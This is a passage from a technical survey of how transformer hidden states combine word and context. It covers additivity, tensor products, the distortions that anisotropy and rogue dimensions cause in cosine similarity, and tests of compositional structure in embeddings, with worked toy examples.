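The toy model from the first section shows the difference. After one attention update, replacing "investor" with "river" moves "bank" by (1, −1) but "tax" by (0.54, −1), because the attention weights differ. Across the four vectors (two words in two contexts), the interaction is 1.1% of the total variance and 3.2% of the within-word variance. The feed-forward step then adds 1 to the first number of the river "bank" and nothing to the other three vectors. That raises the shares to 6.5% and 17%, even though both steps only add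 to the existing vector.

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) splits a hidden state by source token, using the attention weights and replacing the feed-forward network's non-linear function with a straight line that matches it at the current input. The pieces add up exactly to the hidden state, apart from a term for the biases. *DePass* (2025) similarly carries separate components through every layer and divides each neuron's output among them. But the attention weights and the neurons' activity change with the sentence, so "river" gets a different piece in each sentence. The pieces add up by construction, and would do so even in a model with no additive structure.

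Training on additive data does not guarantee additive hidden states either. *Everyone Was Right* describes small networks trained on an artificial language in which a word and its class contributed separately and additively to the scores of the next token. Non-linear networks still developed a detectable interaction between the two in 45% of runs, compared with 5% expected by chance. The interaction was small, with a median of 0.6% in the widest networks. Linear networks cannot develop one because linear maps preserve addition.

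In 2024, Trager and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict a third symbol from two others. When each part was a separate token, the embeddings were roughly additive even before training. When the researchers scrambled the pairs so that the parts no longer matched the tokens, additivity was absent at first and emerged during training. When the data had no independent parts, training removed the initial additivity. The architecture therefore tends to produce sums of tokens at first, but whether they last depends on what the model has to learn.

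### How normalization disturbs sums

Normalization rescales vectors to a standard length at each layer, which is another source of interaction between word and context. The divisor depends on the whole vector, and so on both the word and the context. Suppose the words are (1, 0) and (3, 0) and the contexts are (0, 1) and (0, 3). Changing the context adds (0, 2) to either word. After each vector is divided by its length, the same change moves the first word by (−0.39, 0.24) and the second by (−0.24, 0.39).

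Example A still works after normalization, because its four vectors already have the same length. In general, vectors of equal length can be additive only if every word effect is perpendicular to every context effect. In the squared length of $\mu + a_w + b_c$, only the term $2\,a_w \cdot b_c$ depends on the word and the context together. This term sums to zero over words for each context and over contexts for each word, so the other terms cannot cancel it, and it must be zero if the length is constant.

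Some measured effects come close to meeting this condition. Song and Zhong found average cosines of 0.04–0.05 between position and text effects in GPT-2 and BERT, but 0.15–0.32 in BLOOM and Llama 2. In *Everyone Was Right*, removing the direction that separates the classes eliminates less than 1% of the word effect. Normalization may do little damage in such cases, but the condition is necessary, not sufficient, and vectors that meet it can still have a large interaction.

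### Adjectives as matrices

Parts can be combined linearly by matrix multiplication as well as by addition. In 2010, Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli proposed representing nouns as vectors and adjectives as matrices, so that the vector for "green house" is the matrix for "green" multiplied by the vector for "house". Each adjective has the same matrix in every phrase, but its effect depends on the noun, just as halving always multiplies by 0.5 but subtracts more from 10 than from 4.

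If $\bar{A}$ is the average adjective matrix and $\bar{n}$ the average noun, the interaction between adjective $A$ and noun $n$ is

$$(A - \bar{A})(n - \bar{n})$$

It can be large, but it follows a rule, so someone who knows $A$ and $n$ can compute it for a pair that has never occurred.

The rule that adjectives act as matrices constrains little when there are few nouns. A matrix for vectors of 768 numbers has 589,824 entries, enough to map up to 768 noun vectors to any chosen results if the noun vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). MIT-States has 245 objects, so a perfect fit to its phrases would be no evidence for the rule. Testing the rule requires fitting each matrix on some nouns and checking it on others.

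### Tensor products and word order

Unlike a plain sum of word vectors, the tensor product representations that Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990 distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" by attaching each word to its role. Each word (the "filler") has a vector $f$, and each role, such as subject, has a vector $r$. Their tensor product $f \otimes r$ is a table of every entry of $f$ multiplied by every entry of $r$, and the sum of these tables represents the sentence.

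Let "dog" be (1, 2), "man" (3, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1), and leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. Then

$$\text{dog bites man} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{man bites dog} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A plain sum would give (4, 3) for both. Multiplying the first table by (1, 0) gives (1, 2), the vector for "dog", so a linear operation is enough to identify who did the biting.

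Whether this counts as additive depends on the choice of parts. If the parts are "what the subject is" and "what the object is", it is exactly additive, because replacing "dog" with "cat" as the subject changes the sentence's representation by $(f_{\text{cat}} - f_{\text{dog}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}$, whatever the object is. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derive vector analogies between sentences from this fact. If the parts are instead the word and its role, as in *Everyone Was Right*, the same representation has an interaction, $(f - \bar{f}) \otimes (r - \bar{r})$.

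A sum with unrelated vectors for "dog as subject" and "dog as object" would also distinguish the two sentences. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, think this unlikely because it requires so many vectors. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, it would need a million, whereas tensor products need 50,020.

They fitted tensor products to the hidden states of seven language models, including Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-20B. When they replaced the original states with the approximation, the models' behaviour changed little. They also moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

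A close fit alone does not favour tensor products over a separate vector for each pairing of word and role. In their activation-patching experiments, Zhang and McCoy used 77 occupations as subjects and objects and five verbs, which makes 159 pairings. Their model had word vectors of 128 numbers, role vectors of four numbers and a freely adjustable linear map, which is enough to give every pairing its own vector. Tests on new pairings are more informative. McCoy and colleagues fitted their approximation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked when "scientist" was the subject, a case for which a table of unrelated vectors would have had no entry.

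### What remains of the tension

Context dependence allows a model to use interactions, but the architecture does not prevent linear structure. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, constructed transformers by hand that predict which words can come next under simple grammars with limited nesting. Each layer stores grammatical categories, such as "noun phrase", in their own linear subspace of the residual stream. These transformers have no normalization, and their attention weights depend only on position, which removes two of the sources of interaction described above. The result proves that such structure is possible in a simplified transformer, but it does not show that trained models have it.

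An interaction between words rules out a plain sum, but each word may still contribute the same thing everywhere, since matrices and tensor products also produce interactions. An interaction conflicts more seriously with compositional structure when it follows no rule and the model has in effect memorized what "high" does to "seas". A good fit to known combinations can't rule out memorization, because a flexible enough rule will fit them all. Stronger evidence of a rule would be that contributions measured in some combinations predict the vectors of others.

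## Whether cosine similarity measures context dependence reliably

Cosine similarity alone does not measure context dependence reliably, because it depends heavily on whatever all the vectors in a layer have in common. The usual correction subtracts the average similarity between random words, but this removes only part of that influence. The problem affects every comparison between layers or models, including the recent finding that language models separate a word's senses most in their middle layers.

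### One shared coordinate can raise every cosine

A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In word2vec, no coordinate contributed more than 3% of the average cosine. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of it. One coordinate contributed 88% in layer 11 of BERT, and one contributed 99.6% in layer 11 of XLNet, another transformer. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions.

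A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose the informative part of every vector has length 1. Two occurrences of the same word have a cosine of 0.6, and unrelated words have a cosine of 0. Now give every vector one more coordinate, always with the same value $m$. This adds $m^2$ to every dot product and every squared length, so a cosine of $c$ becomes

$$\frac{m^2 + c}{m^2 + 1}$$

| Shared coordinate $m$ | Same word | Unrelated words (baseline) | Difference | Difference / (1 − baseline) |
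|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.006 | 0.60 |

The informative parts are the same in every row. Yet the raw similarity approaches 1, as if context hardly mattered, while the difference from the baseline approaches 0, as if context determined everything. Ethayarajh's adjusted self-similarity is the fourth column, so it falls whenever the shared part of the vectors grows. Dividing by one minus the baseline recovers the original 0.6. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, correct their similarities this way, with $s$ for the raw cosine and $\mu$ for the baseline of the layer:

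$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - \mu}{1 - \mu}$$

### Rogue dimensions that vary

A rogue coordinate can also distort cosines without raising their average. Suppose the extra coordinate is 10 for half of the tokens and −10 for the rest. Any two tokens then have a cosine of about 0.99 if the coordinate has the same sign in both, and about −0.99 otherwise. The average is close to zero, so the baseline does not reveal the distortion.

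Rogue dimensions in real models seem to combine both problems. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate were always 180, any two tokens would have a cosine of about 0.99. The actual average cosine is below 0.89, so the coordinate must vary a good deal.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested how much these coordinates affect which tokens look similar. They deleted the coordinate with the largest contribution and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained. The new cosines explained 99.8% in word2vec, 4.6% in BERT's layer 11, and 2.8% in XLNet's last layer. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after one deletion and 23% after three. Cosine similarity in these layers therefore depends mostly on a few of the 768 coordinates.

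The few coordinates that dominated the cosines had much less influence on the models' predictions. The researchers tested this by setting single coordinates to zero and measuring how much the predicted words changed. These dominant coordinates were strongly related to a token's position and to punctuation.

### What each remedy repairs

Besides the two baseline corrections, researchers often centre the vectors, by subtracting the average vector of the layer, or standardise them, by also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The two toy cases show where each remedy works:

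| Remedy | Coordinate that is always 10 | Coordinate that is 10 or −10 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the baseline | Leaves differences too small | Changes nothing | Not comparable across layers |
| Subtract the baseline and rescale | Restores the cosines | Changes nothing | Magnifies errors when the baseline is near 1 |
| Centre | Restores the cosines | Changes nothing | Depends on the texts behind the average |
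| Standardise | Restores the cosines | Cuts it to the weight of any other coordinate | Gives faint, possibly irrelevant coordinates equal weight |

(A coordinate that never varies has a standard deviation of zero, so in that case one would simply drop it after centring.)

Only standardising handles both cases. After Timkey and van Schijndel applied it, cosines agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity, and the upper layers no longer looked much worse than the lower ones. They also repeated the 2019 analyses with and without the rogue dimensions and found the results extremely sensitive to those dimensions.

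However, some directions with high variance are evidently useful, and standardising may weaken them along with the rogue ones. Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, gave multiple-choice questions to five recent models and measured how evenly the variance of the hidden states was spread over all directions. The spread became much less even in the middle-to-late layers, the same layers where the hidden states split into clusters by answer. When the researchers intervened to prevent this change, the clusters failed to form properly and accuracy fell.

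Their measure, IsoScore, also differs from the average cosine in what it counts as anisotropy. A round cloud of points far from the origin has an average cosine close to 1 but a perfect IsoScore, because IsoScore doesn't depend on where the cloud is centered. The toy example with the varying coordinate has an average cosine close to 0 but a low IsoScore. Two papers that use different measures can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a layer is anisotropic, even if they analyze the same vectors.

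### Where the shared direction comes from

If we scale many vectors to length 1, their average pairwise cosine nearly equals the squared length of their mean. A high baseline therefore always means that the vectors share a direction, but the reason training produces this shared direction still needs explaining.

An influential answer, from Gao and colleagues in 2019, points to rare words. One step of training on a hidden state $h$ changes the output vector $e_w$ of each possible next word by

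$$\Delta e_w = -\eta\,(p_w - y_w)\,h$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $p_w$ is the predicted probability of $w$, and $y_w$ is 1 if $w$ really came next and 0 otherwise. Whenever another word comes next, $e_w$ moves slightly away from the hidden state. Frequent words regularly get pulled back toward the contexts they occur in. Rare words hardly ever do, so they all drift the same way, against the average hidden state. Biś and colleagues added in 2021 that subtracting the mean vector leaves a nearly isotropic space.

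This biases cosine similarity by word frequency, so two rare words can score as similar just because both are rare. Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that the mean and the few strongest directions of static embeddings encode frequency more than meaning, and proposed removing both.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that rare words can't fully explain anisotropy. Models that read and predict characters or bytes have no long tail of rare words, yet the ones tested were, if anything, more anisotropic than the other models. Speech transformers had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most convolutional networks for images, which aren't transformers, were isotropic.

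They suggest that attention itself is responsible. Even an untrained transformer block made its outputs slightly more alike than its inputs. During BERT's training, the average query and the average key drifted along a common line, in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last. Meanwhile, attention concentrated on fewer tokens. They think the drift makes this concentration easier by producing larger attention scores.

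The formula for attention supports only part of this. Let $\bar{k}$ be the average key and $k'_j$ what is particular to the key of token $j$. The score is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot \bar{k} + q_i \cdot k'_j$$

The first term is the same for every token $j$, so the softmax cancels it. A drift that all keys share therefore cannot sharpen attention, however large it makes the scores, but a drift in the queries can, because it raises the scores of the same keys for every query. The common drift of queries and keys is real, but its purpose is less clear than the paper suggests.

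The title's claim that anisotropy is inherent is also too strong. Godey and colleagues themselves found an image transformer, MiT, with isotropic vectors. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, then found isotropic embeddings in the larger Pythia language models. Their explanation is that these models tune the final layer normalization for isotropy, which means the layers below could still be anisotropic. The explanation is plausible because layer normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds another, so it can shrink a rogue coordinate or cancel an offset. The simpler normalization in Llama and Qwen models only multiplies, so it can shrink a shared coordinate but not shift it back to zero.

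The counterexample shows that anisotropy is not universal, but it is still the norm. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), which follows Pythia and two other model families through training, still treats it as a serious obstacle to inferring meaning from embedding geometry. Anyone who uses cosine similarity therefore has to measure the baseline similarity in each layer of each model.

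### Baselines in newer models

Baseline cosines are high in recent models. For pairs of unrelated questions, Park, Yoon and colleagues report averages of 0.79 in Aya-Expanse-8B, 0.87 in Llama 3.3 70B, 0.91 to 0.93 in three Qwen3.5 models and 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, rescaling multiplies every difference and every measurement error by 48. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports values between 0.74 and 0.98 for program code across all layers of three models.

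Both sets of figures describe averages over all the tokens of a text, and averaging raises cosines. If single tokens have equal length and an average cosine of $c$, and the tokens within a text are no more alike than others, then the averages of two texts with $m$ tokens each have a cosine of

$$\frac{m\,c}{1 + (m-1)\,c}$$

With $c = 0.4$ and $m = 15$, the formula gives 0.91. The Qwen3.5 figures are therefore compatible with a much lower baseline for individual words, so they are not a suitable baseline to subtract from a word's self-similarity. The formula also predicts higher similarity between longer texts. Before Diera and colleagues controlled for length, a programming language's similarity to English in Qwen2.5-Coder had a rank correlation of up to 0.96 with the average length of its programs.

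Most of the crowding of vectors into similar directions arises inside the network. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the input token vectors of six models and found average cosines of 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3, 0.02 in Qwen3-32B, 0.05 in GPT-OSS-120B and 0.13 in Llama-3.2-1B. Only the very small SmolLM2-135M reached 0.45. Shravan describes GPT-OSS as by far the most anisotropic of the larger models because its mean vector is about 60 times as long as the next longest. But that length means little by itself, since an average cosine of 0.05 implies that the mean is short compared with the vectors it averages.

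*Learning to Look at the Other Side* measured the baseline similarity between random words in each layer of Llama models. It jumped in the second layer, stayed fairly level through the middle layers and generally rose again toward the end. Training Sheared-Llama to attend in both directions raised it in every layer, so the causal mask does not cause embeddings to crowd together. The most anisotropic version, which had further training on labelled sentence pairs, still did better than the others on most tests of word meaning. Crowded embeddings can therefore still contain information about meaning, but extracting it takes a trained classifier rather than raw cosine similarity.

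### Two senses of one word, layer by layer

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, examined what happens to the senses of ambiguous words in GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). They used homonyms, such as "bank", and words that could be called drifted polysemes because they gained a new sense from an old one, such as "mouse" for the computer device or "cloud" for online storage. Depending on the model, 156 to 167 homonym sentence pairs and 86 to 94 drifted-polyseme pairs passed the checks.

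At every layer, the researchers computed the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the word's hidden states in the two sentences. They also applied the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's hidden state as if it came from the last layer and multiplies it by the model's output matrix to see which next words would be most likely. They measured the difference between the two resulting predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

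As a causal test, Scott and colleagues used activation patching, copying a hidden state from one sentence into the other. They then counted how many of the ten most likely next words matched those for the sentence that supplied the hidden state. Patching required sentences with matching token positions, which left 66 to 86 homonym pairs. The table gives the results for homonyms, with mean distances for GPT-2 and median distances for the other two models. The patching ranges cover both directions of the swap.

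| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Distance, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Distance, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Predictions transferred, GPT-2 Small | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Predictions transferred, Llama-3.2-3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Predictions transferred, Qwen2.5-32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

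The distance between senses grows up to the middle layers and then partly shrinks, though in Qwen it rises steeply again in the last layer. But the predictions keep diverging. In GPT-2, their average divergence grows from 2 in the early layers to 11 in the middle layers and 16 in the late ones, and it increases in the same order in the other two models. Drifted words behaved almost exactly like homonyms.

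Distance and prediction also changed by different amounts in Llama when the researchers set the output of a single layer to zero. The distance between the senses in later layers fell by only 4–14%, while the divergence of the predictions fell by 95–100%. In GPT-2 and Qwen, both fell sharply if the layer was an early one, and both were fairly well preserved if it was late. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers still contain the difference between the senses, in a form that cosine similarity largely fails to measure.

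### How far the middle-layer peak can be trusted

These cosine distances are not corrected for anisotropy. Suppose random words in Qwen had an average distance of 0.9 in the middle layers and 0.6 in the late ones. The two senses would then be 70% as far apart as random words in both sets of layers (0.63 / 0.9 and 0.42 / 0.6), and the apparent return would only reflect a more crowded space. Scott and colleagues reply that, according to earlier work, decoders are most crowded in the *middle*, so raw distances understate the peak. The rise in anisotropy toward the last layers in *Learning to Look at the Other Side* is evidence against this, at least for its Llama models.

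Studies that did correct their similarities offer some support for the peak, so it is probably real, although its size is uncertain. Scott and colleagues discuss results from Ma and colleagues (2025), who found that senses in Llama and Qwen models separate and then draw closer again. Marques and colleagues mention a similar result by Zhu Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that Llama 2 distinguishes word meanings best around layers 6 to 8 of its 32.

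The peak may have little to do with senses. As a control, the researchers measured words whose sense does not change, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama, the median distance for these words was 0.11 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle and 0.19 in the late ones, so it also peaked in the middle. Subtracting these medians from those for homonyms leaves 0.37, 0.32 and 0.29. By this crude estimate, the part of the distance that could be due to sense is largest in the early layers and shrinks steadily, with no peak in the middle.

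Some of the sentence pairs also can't test what they are supposed to. The list used with all three models includes "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". All three models are causal decoders, which process "pen" without seeing the words after it, so its hidden state is the same in both sentences. The distance between the two vectors at "pen" must therefore be zero. The predicted next words must also be the same, although the pair needed a difference in them to pass the checks. Presumably the researchers took at least some vectors from a later word, where the two sentences differ in more than the sense of "pen".

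The growing divergence of predictions also has a partly mechanical explanation. The softmax is sensitive to the length of vectors, which cosine similarity ignores. If two possible next words have scores of (2, 1) in one sentence and (1, 2) in the other, the cosine between the score vectors is 0.8 and the divergence of the predictions is 0.46. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the cosine at 0.8 but raises the divergence to 10. Hidden states tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so unless one normalizes them before applying the logit lens, the predictions will diverge more even if the angle between the states stays the same.

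The 95% transfer in late layers is nearly inevitable. After the last layer, the hidden state at a position fully determines the next-word prediction there, so copying the state must also copy the prediction. The 66–79% transfer in middle layers is more informative because it shows that the hidden state already contains much of what determines the prediction.

The study is compatible with Ethayarajh's claim that a word's vectors become more context-specific with depth. Ethayarajh's 2019 measure covers all the ways a word's contexts differ, and Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's variance measurements support the same trend. A word's vectors can keep gaining contextual information unrelated to its sense while those for its different senses become more similar. But it does not follow that more context-specific vectors are better at telling senses apart, and the common habit of using the last layer to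 compare meanings is not justified.

### Measures that use labelled senses or domains

Wang and Zhang's comparison holds the sense constant and covers the last layers of seven models. The table leaves out GPT-2 and XLNet because their averages are all so close to 1 that rounding hides the differences. The last column applies the rescaling described above to the same-word figures.

| Model | Same word, same sense | Different words, same sense | Random words | Same word, rescaled |
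|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| DeBERTa | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| SenseBERT | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The choice of correction affects which model looks more consistent. Subtracting the similarity between random words leaves 0.20 for BERT and 0.11 for RoBERTa, which makes BERT look nearly twice as consistent. After rescaling, RoBERTa scores clearly higher. SenseBERT, a version of BERT also trained to predict broad sense categories, scores higher than BERT with either correction.

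In BERT, two different words with the same sense are almost as similar as two occurrences of one word. Wang and Zhang also replaced the word with BERT's blank token, so that the model saw only the surrounding text, and the average same-sense similarity fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. This could mean that most of the consistency comes from similar contexts and very little from the word, which would also weaken the earlier estimate that about 20% of a BERT vector belongs to the word in its sense. However, the blanks all start from the same token vector, which probably raises their similarity whatever the context, and the study gives no baseline for random blanks. It also gives no average for one word in two different senses, which is needed to separate the effect of the word from that of the sense.

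Labelling senses by hand is slow. Marques and colleagues propose using the subject of a text as a substitute. Their toolkit collects a fixed word form, such as "current", from Wikipedia articles on electricity, finance and physical geography. For each occurrence $i$ it computes a silhouette score:

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max(a(i),\, b(i))}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the average cosine distance to the other occurrences from the same subject, and $b(i)$ is the average distance to those from the other subject. If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, the score is 0.6. A score near 0 means the two groups overlap, and a score of 1 means they are perfectly separate.

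The silhouette score needs no baseline for anisotropy caused by a constant coordinate that all vectors share, an advantage the manual does not mention. Such a coordinate, as in the first toy example, shrinks every cosine distance by the same factor. With $m = 3$, the distances become 0.02 and 0.05, and the score is still 0.6. A rogue coordinate that varies can still distort the score.

Marques and colleagues compare only two subjects at a time, because the standard score for three or more uses only the nearest other group. Suppose occurrences about electricity have an average distance of 0.2 from one another, 0.25 from those about oceans and 0.6 from those about finance. Their score is 0.2 when all three subjects are pooled. In separate comparisons, it is 0.2 against oceans and 0.67 against finance, so pooling would hide the clear separation between electricity and finance.

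The manual describes the method but reports no results, so we don't yet know whether the silhouette follows the rise and fall that Scott and colleagues found. The toolkit doesn't test for statistical significance, and it would compute a score from only a handful of occurrences. More seriously, articles on electricity share a vocabulary, which may affect the embedding of every word in them. The two senses of "current" could then separate because of topic alone. Running the same calculation on a word with one sense, such as "increase", would show how much separation the topic produces by itself.

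None of the available measures isolates a change of meaning. The table lists what each one detects, including those from earlier sections.

| Measure | What it detects | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Raw self-similarity | How far a word's vectors differ in direction | Approaches 1 when all vectors share a large component |
| Self-similarity minus the baseline | The same, compared with random words | Shrinks toward 0 as the baseline approaches 1 |
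| Self-similarity, rescaled | The same, on a common scale for all layers | Magnifies errors at high baselines and misses rogue coordinates that vary |
| Intra-sentence similarity | Whether the words of a sentence become more alike | Compares each word with a mean that includes the word |
| Maximum explainable variance | Whether one direction accounts for a word's vectors | Can change from 90% to 1% if one centres the vectors |
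| Within-word share of variance | How much of the total spread lies within words | Counts position and topic as well as sense, and a few large coordinates can dominate |
| Lexical contribution ratio | Whether a shared word or a shared meaning matters more | A shared topic can pass for a shared meaning |
| Same-sense similarity | How much a word varies when its sense is fixed | Occurrences with the same sense often have similar contexts |
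| Silhouette score | Whether senses or subjects form separate groups | Topic can pass for sense, and pooling hides clear separations |
| Interaction share | Whether context moves different words differently | Requires every word in every context and picks up sampling noise |
| Divergence of predictions | Whether two hidden states favour different next words | Grows with the length of the vectors |
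| Activation patching | Whether a hidden state causes a prediction | Succeeds in the last layers by construction |

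## How well sums of parts predict transformer embeddings

Sums of fixed parts predict the embeddings of new phrases and sentences much better than chance, but shared wording and anisotropy can inflate the scores. The vector for "toothache" may resemble the sum of the vectors for "tooth" and "ache" just because the model has processed nearly the same text twice. In an anisotropic model, even unrelated vectors have a high cosine similarity. Most of the tests use one vector for a whole word, phrase or sentence, so they provide little evidence about the hidden state of a word such as "green" inside a sentence.

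### Same words, different order

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, tested how much the similarity of phrase vectors depends on shared words. They compared five transformers, including BERT and RoBERTa, on 3,345 pairs of short phrases that people had rated for similarity. The cosines between the models' phrase vectors agreed well with the ratings. When they kept only the 410 pairs whose phrases contain the same words in opposite orders, such as "law school" and "school law", the correlation often fell to about zero, and it stayed below 0.3 even when the phrases appeared in full sentences.

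People rated the similarity of "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that of "law school" and "school law" at 0.38. A plain sum of word vectors would give both pairs a cosine of 1. The low correlation is therefore expected if the phrase vectors are close to unordered sums. It shows that the vectors don't capture much of what the phrases mean, but it isn't evidence against additive structure.

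Besides measuring cosine similarity, Yu and Ettinger trained classifiers to recognize paraphrases. The classifiers were very accurate until every pair, paraphrase or not, shared exactly half its words. Accuracy then dropped to about 60% at best, compared with 50% for guessing.

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, tested sums directly on 823,000 phrases from a collection of texts with hand-marked grammar. They split each phrase in two, for instance "green eggs" and "and ham", and predicted its vector $r(x)$ from the vectors of the two parts. In BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, the rule that generally worked best was

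$$r(x) \approx \alpha_1\, r(a) + \alpha_2\, r(b) + \beta$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are two numbers and $\beta$ is one vector, all the same for every phrase. The second part usually got more weight (20 against 12 in BERT).

Since $\beta$ can absorb whatever all phrase vectors have in common, a high cosine between prediction and phrase is weak evidence that the rule predicts that particular phrase. Liu and Neubig therefore divided the prediction's distance from the right phrase by its distance from a random one, and the rule still did best in most cases. Dividing corrects for the common mean but not for the wording a phrase shares with its parts, which together contain every word of the phrase.

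### Rebuilding embeddings from labels

*Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) starts from labels instead of embedding the parts separately. It uses 2,458 sentences from a dialogue dataset that marks the concepts in each sentence. For example, a request for an adventure movie at a particular theatre in Newark has the labels "location", "theater name" and "genre". The 47 concepts occur in 90 combinations. The sentence vectors came from SBERT (a small encoder trained to compare sentences), an OpenAI embedding model and Llama 2 7B.

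Their first test was canonical correlation analysis. Let row $i$ of a matrix $A$ have a 1 for each concept in sentence $i$ and a 0 for every other concept, and let row $i$ of $U$ be the sentence's embedding. The method looks for a weighted sum of the labels and a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

$$\rho = \max_{a,\,b}\; \text{corr}(A a,\; U b)$$

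It then finds further pairs of weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For SBERT and the OpenAI model, the correlations were clearly higher than when the researchers shuffled the labels.

In the second test, Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the sentences with the same concepts, which gave 90 vectors, one for each combination of concepts. They held out each vector in turn and used the other 89 to find the concept vectors $X$ that best satisfy $AX = U$. They then added up the concept vectors for the missing combination to predict the held-out vector, and compared the two.

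The held-out test is more informative for two reasons. Canonical correlation chooses its weights on the same sentences it is scored on, so with enough coordinates it can match any labels. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates, more than there are sentences, so even shuffled labels would normally reach a correlation of 1. (The researchers left Llama out of this test because of its many dimensions.) Canonical correlation also needs only *some* directions that follow the labels, and ignores the rest of the vector. Here is a toy set that passes it perfectly:

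| | bike | house |
|---|---|---|
| blue | (0, 0, 9) | (0, 1, −9) |
| green | (1, 0, −9) | (1, 1, 9) |

The first number is 1 exactly when the colour is green, and the second is 1 exactly when the object is a house, so the canonical correlations are 1. But predicting the vector for "green house" from the other three phrases gives (1, 0, −9) + (0, 1, −9) − (0, 0, 9) = (1, 1, −27), which has a cosine of −0.98 with the actual vector.

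The held-out predictions did far better on the real sentences. The table gives their cosine with the actual vectors, the same cosine with shuffled labels, and the difference between the two divided by one minus the shuffled cosine, as in the correction for anisotropy. The last column shows how often the right combination was among the five nearest to the prediction. With shuffled labels, this happened 4–5% of the time.

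| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Rescaled | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 59% |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 52% |

Shuffled labels score as high as 0.82 because every combination has three or four concepts, so each concept vector can carry about a third of the common mean. Llama has the highest rescaled score, but it has the smallest gap between real and shuffled labels and is the worst at finding the right combination. The data therefore don't support a ranking of the models, but a common mean can't explain the results for any of the three.

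The result applies to averages of about 27 sentences each. Averaging removes most of what is particular to a sentence, including much of the effect of its context, so a single sentence would probably be harder to predict. Sentences with the same labels are also likely to share words such as "movie" and "theater".

### Changes with training and depth

Guo and colleagues conclude that additive structure grows steadily as BERT is trained. They repeated the held-out test on versions of BERT saved at different points in training, using the vector of the special marker token for each sentence:

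| Training steps | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Rescaled | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 55% |
| 100,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 48% |

The cosine keeps rising for a while after 20,000 steps, but so does the cosine for shuffled labels. The rescaled score makes nearly all its gains in the first 20,000 steps and then stays about level.

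The untrained network is the best evidence that shared wording matters. It found the right combination as often as the network trained for a million steps, although random weights contain no information about theatres or genres, so its success can only have come from repeated words. The differences between its vectors are tiny compared with their common mean, so the cosines barely reflect them.

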